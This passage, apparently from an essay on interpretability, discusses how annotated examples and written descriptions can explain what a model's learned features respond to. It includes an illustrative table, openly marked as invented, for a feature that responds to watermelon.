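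The other five show that notes don't always prevent mistakes. Claude described one feature as responding to the amino acid proline at structural boundaries, but the feature was active on 86.5% of all prolines, so the position hardly mattered. Two of the failures may not be real, because they rest on only four and seven activations in the claimed context. Notes can include only what biologists have already recorded, so they are less useful for a feature that tracks something unknown.

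Annotated examples are still a kind of ostension, because the reader has to work out what they share. Many practical displays will probably combine them with a description of the feature itself. The final output of Han and colleagues' system, for instance, includes a written description and texts that reliably activate the feature. But adding a description can also do harm. Tian and colleagues' writing model produced worse texts after seeing one that was too general.

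A mixed entry for the watermelon feature might have the heading "meaning, not spelling" and this table, with invented activations:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| "a cold watermelon in the cool box and the beach an hour away" | 9 |
| "una rodaja de sandía" | 7 |
| "a glass of watermelon juice" | 3 |
| "a cold pear in the cool box and the beach an hour away" | 0 |
| "a watermelon-pink lipstick" | 0 |

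A reader can check the heading against the rows, because the Spanish text activates the feature and the lipstick doesn't. The pear shows that other fruit probably doesn't activate it, and the juice shows that the feature responds weakly to watermelon in another form. The table doesn't show whether a cantaloupe would activate the feature.
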